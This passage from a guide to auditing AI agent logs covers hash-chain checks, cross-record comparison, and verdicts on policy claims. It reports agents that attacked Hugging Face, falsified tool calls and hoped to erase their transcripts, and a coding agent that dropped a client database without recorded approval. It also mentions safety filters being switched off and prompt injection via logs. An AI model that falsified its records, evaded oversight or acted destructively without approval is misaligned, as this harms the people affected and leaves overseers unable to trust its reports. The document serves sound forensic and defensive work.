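A passing result may not cover every log file or the whole period requested. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, has a command that checks the audit logs of its CloudTrail service. The command works backwards through a chain of signed digest files, each holding the hashes of a group of log files, and reports any period it can't validate. In a sample from AWS, all 3 digest files and all 15 log files are valid, but the results cover only 2 of the 3 hours and 16 minutes the user asked about. According to AWS, the command also ignores log files that no digest lists. An auditor should therefore check which times and files a result covers before relying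 on "15/15 valid".

When a check fails, the cause is often innocent. Ayer, in *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures*, counts 23 failures of public certificate logs between 2016 and 2025. Only one resulted from a security compromise. Six came from accepting entries first and merging them into the log later, six from an unsuitable way of storing data, and two from cosmic rays. These figures may understate the chance of tampering in a dispute, because the organizations that run certificate logs rarely gain from a failure, while an operator accused of deleting a database might.

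Google's Chrome browser treats nearly every log incident as if it were deliberate, so it doesn't have to determine the motive. *Upcoming Retirement of DigiCert Log Server 2* explains that Chrome can do this because it requires promises from several logs and can manage without one of them. The auditor, however, has only one log of the coding agent's run, so they have to work out what went wrong.

When an entry's SHA-256 hash doesn't match, the number of differing bits can help distinguish tampering from a hardware fault. Editing the entry changes about half of the hash's 256 bits, so a single wrong bit, as in the Yeti 2022 log, points to faulty hardware.

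A copy held elsewhere can also help. *Oak 2022*, an incident report on another certificate log, describes how the log's keeper recovered the correct data for all 370 corrupted entries from a mirror run by Google.

The location of a failure also helps identify its cause. If every entry before a software update fails, the update is the likely cause. A random fault that damages a single entry out of 100,000 has a one in 100,000 chance of hitting the disputed entry, number 70,000. A lone failure there is therefore suspicious, unless the deletion itself crashed the logger.

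### Comparing separately written records

The auditor then compares the harness's log with the outside records in both directions, to find invented entries as well as missing ones.

OpenAI and Hugging Face made a small comparison of this kind in July 2026, when neither knew that they were investigating the same attack. On July 20, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored on an outside service. According to OpenAI, Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while responding to its own break-in. Hugging Face's investigation had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same account on the outside service. Because the two companies had kept their records separately, these matches are strong evidence that the incidents were connected, but they don't establish that either company's records were complete.

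A mismatch between records takes more care to interpret, because a harness may log one command while the network software sends it twice, or the two clocks may disagree by a minute. Matching records by a shared identifier or the exact command is safer than matching by time.

### The external-email case

Zhao works through the example of a hypothetical firm whose agent summarizes documents and emails them. The firm says that a person approves every external email. The claim to check is narrower than that. It is that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026 complied with version 3 of a policy called P-7. The policy requires a signed-in person to approve the recipient and the attachment's hash through the firm's authorization server before the email is sent. One approval can cover several documents for the same recipient.

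Three records bear on the claim. The agent writes its own log, the authorization server logs permissions, and the mail gateway logs every delivery. The auditor can reach one of three verdicts:

- **Contradicted:** the records establish that the agent sent an email that broke the policy. If the violation is a missing permission, the server's log must be complete for the period in which somebody could have granted it.
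- **Supported:** the evidence shows that the records captured every relevant email and that each one complied.
- **Undecidable:** the records establish neither. The auditor names the record that is missing.

The case goes through five states of the evidence:

| State | Evidence | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| A | Only the agent's settings, which let it email any address and include an approval step | The claim is undecidable, because settings don't show what the agent sent |
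| B | For one email, all three logs agree on the recipient and attachment, and a person approved it four seconds before delivery | This email complied |
| C | For another, the agent logged a confirmation in its chat window and the gateway delivered the email, but the server's complete log holds no permission | This email broke the policy, so the claim is contradicted |
| D | A third email names no permission, and the server's log for that hour is lost | Undecidable for this email |
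| E | The agent's signed log passes its checks and lists three emails, but the gateway delivered four from the agent's account | Undecidable for the fourth email, because a person may have used the same account |

In state D, the auditor should report the lost log as a record-keeping failure but not as a violation of P-7, because the permission may have existed. This is fair to an honest firm, but it could reward a dishonest one for losing the hour of records that would show a violation. Zhao leaves open who should bear the uncertainty when a record doesn't show what happened. The firm and its customers could settle that in their contract, for example by making the firm liable whenever a required record is missing. The auditor's verdict would still be "undecidable", because the contract would determine only who is liable.

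State E is easier to prevent. If the gateway recorded which program sent each email, the auditor could tell the agent's emails from a person's.

### Why one exception is enough

The claim covers every email, so a single violation makes it false, regardless of the evidence about other emails. In state C, the gateway's log and the agent's own entry both show that the agent sent the email. The server's log is complete and contains no permission for that email, so the agent sent it without permission.

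Supporting the claim takes much more evidence. If the agent sent 400 relevant emails in March and the auditor has matched 399 to valid permissions, the last one might still break the policy. Even matching all 400 isn't enough if the agent could have sent an email by a route that bypassed the gateway, because the log could omit a violation and show no sign of it.

An auditor who finds an apparent exception should therefore test it thoroughly, mainly by checking whether the agent really sent the email and whether the list of permissions goes back far enough. If somebody could have approved a batch of documents in February, a server log that is complete only for March doesn't establish a violation.

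Zhao hasn't tested this method on auditors, but suggests a test in which researchers plant known violations in a complete set of records, delete some records, and count how often auditors reach the right verdict. A verdict of "undecidable" would count as correct when a deleted record was essential.

### Investigating the Hugging Face attack

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated the agents that attacked Hugging Face. They worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits. OpenAI chose the period they examined, supplied the data and could redact their report. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it estimates at about $400,000 of credits.

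The agents' main message board contained about 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files. The team reassembled these into more than 70,000 messages and files. The team also had about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents, many of them millions of tokens long.

The team had to find out whether OpenAI had given it enough transcripts. For the first two visits it had only about 285, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the attack. The researchers took a random sample of 100 messages from the board and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. Of the 15 messages about attacking Hugging Face, they could trace only 3. METR reports that OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

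OpenAI then provided 1,196 transcripts that it had found with a simple text search, some of which the team already had. In a new sample of 100 messages, the team traced 93 to the exact action that wrote them and linked another 6 to an agent. The team discovered only at this stage that agents had falsified some tool calls. If it had stopped after the second visit, it would have missed one of its most important findings, even though nobody had tampered with the selection.

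The remaining gaps had several innocent causes. Resetting an agent's container (the isolated environment it ran in) erased the most recent part of both its transcript and its memory. One agent noticed messages on the board that it had written but couldn't remember. Other transcripts stopped early for unknown reasons. METR estimates that resets removed 3% to 4% of the agents' activity after they found the board. Some agents had hoped to erase parts of their transcripts, so an auditor who saw only a gap could easily have blamed them for it.

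The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions. The team estimated them from moments when an agent had seen the current time, for example by running a command that displays the date. In about 139,000 tests, the median error was 12 seconds, but the largest was about nine hours. For the coding agent, 12 seconds spans 12 calls, so even a median error could make an approval that came after the database deletion appear to have come before it.

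### Why reading costs more than hashing

The $400,000 works out at about $300 per transcript. OpenAI's own investigation was larger: it used 3 million hours of GPU time and scanned more than 7 billion logs, according to Fortune's *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (2026). Experts who spoke to Fortune valued the computing at $4 million to $15 million, with about $7 million a safe estimate, or roughly a tenth of a cent per log. At that rate, reading the coding agent's 100,000 entries would cost about $100, while replaying their hashes takes about five seconds on one computer.

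A program that checks hashes performs the same short calculation on every entry, regardless of its content. A reader has to connect entries that may be far apart, such as a script written at call 66,400 and a deletion at call 70,000, and has to reread the log for each new question. The METR and Redwood team had an AI model search the whole set of transcripts 12 times, each time for a different kind of behaviour, such as deceiving people or trying to alert them.

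The answers need checking as well. The team's AI readers wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis, and METR acknowledges that the researchers didn't have time to read much of what some searches produced. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* reports that one of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, half-jokingly called the work a "slop-vestigation" because it relied so heavily on AI.

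### AI models as readers

AI readers can still save a lot of time. Hugging Face used them on a log of more than 17,000 attack events to reconstruct the timeline, list the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says this took hours, while such work usually takes days.

The company first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers, which also kept the credentials in the log inside the company. The METR and Redwood team ran into similar filters until OpenAI switched them off. An auditor should arrange access to a suitable model before an incident.

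AI readers also make mistakes that a careful person probably wouldn't. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A second copy of the same model is a poor check on the first. When one copy of GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself taken part in the attack, understated how deceptive an agent had been, the researchers asked a second copy to review the episode, and it suggested that the first had been too harsh because other agents had approved the action.

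An AI reader might also obey an instruction planted in the log, and valid hashes and signatures are no protection. Log text can come from a web page or a stranger's email, so the auditor should treat all of it as untrusted input and take some precautions:

- Give the AI reader a copy of the log, and no tools that could change files or send messages.
- Require an entry number and an exact quotation for every finding, and have a simple program check that the quotation is there.
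- Plant some false entries in a test copy and count how many the reader finds.
- Get a second opinion from a different company's model.
- Have a person read the disputed entries and those around them in full.

Names in the log may also be false. Losey notes in *When AI Agents Go Rogue, the Logs Become Evidence* that the agents themselves realised anyone could post on their board under any name. METR found that 19 of the names on the board had published message-signing keys by July 13. Losey, who writes for lawyers, also recommends preserving any AI-assisted reconstruction along with the raw records. For the coding agent, that would include the auditor's prompts, the model's version and its answers, so that the other side can examine how the auditor reached a conclusion.

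### A verdict on the deleted database

Suppose that on the day of the run the client received a checkpoint covering the first 70,000 entries, signed by two witnesses. The operator's log produces the same root, so nobody has changed entry 70,000 since then. The entry contains the command "drop database clients" and an approval that an employee supposedly gave in the agent's chat window.

The auditor next compares the log with the outside records. The client's database server logged the same command from an account that only the agent uses, and the model provider's copy shows that the model proposed it. The authorization server has no approval for the command. Its entries are numbered without gaps and go back to the day the operator created the agent's account, before which nobody could have approved anything for it. The missing approval contradicts the claim that a person approved every destructive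 command through that server, and the auditor can reach that verdict without checking the agent's other commands.

Small changes in the evidence would change the result:

| Change in the evidence | Verdict on the claim |
|---|---|
| The server's log for that day is missing | Undecidable, unless another command broke the rule |
| The server approved that exact command a minute before it ran | This command complied; the auditor still has to check all the others |
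| The approval covers "clean up the database" but doesn't name the command | Contradicted, because version 4 requires approval of the exact command |
| Several people share the agent's database account, and no record shows who sent the command | Undecidable, unless another command broke the rule |
| The operator's log fails its check at entry 70,000, but the outside records are intact | Still contradicted; the auditor reports the failed check separately |

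Even when the verdict is clear, the auditor's report should list what the records can't establish. They don't show whether the employee clicked the button in the chat window or, if so, understood that it would delete live data. They also don't establish whether the operator owes the client money. If the verdict is undecidable, the report should name the record that would have settled the matter, who was supposed to keep it and when it went missing.
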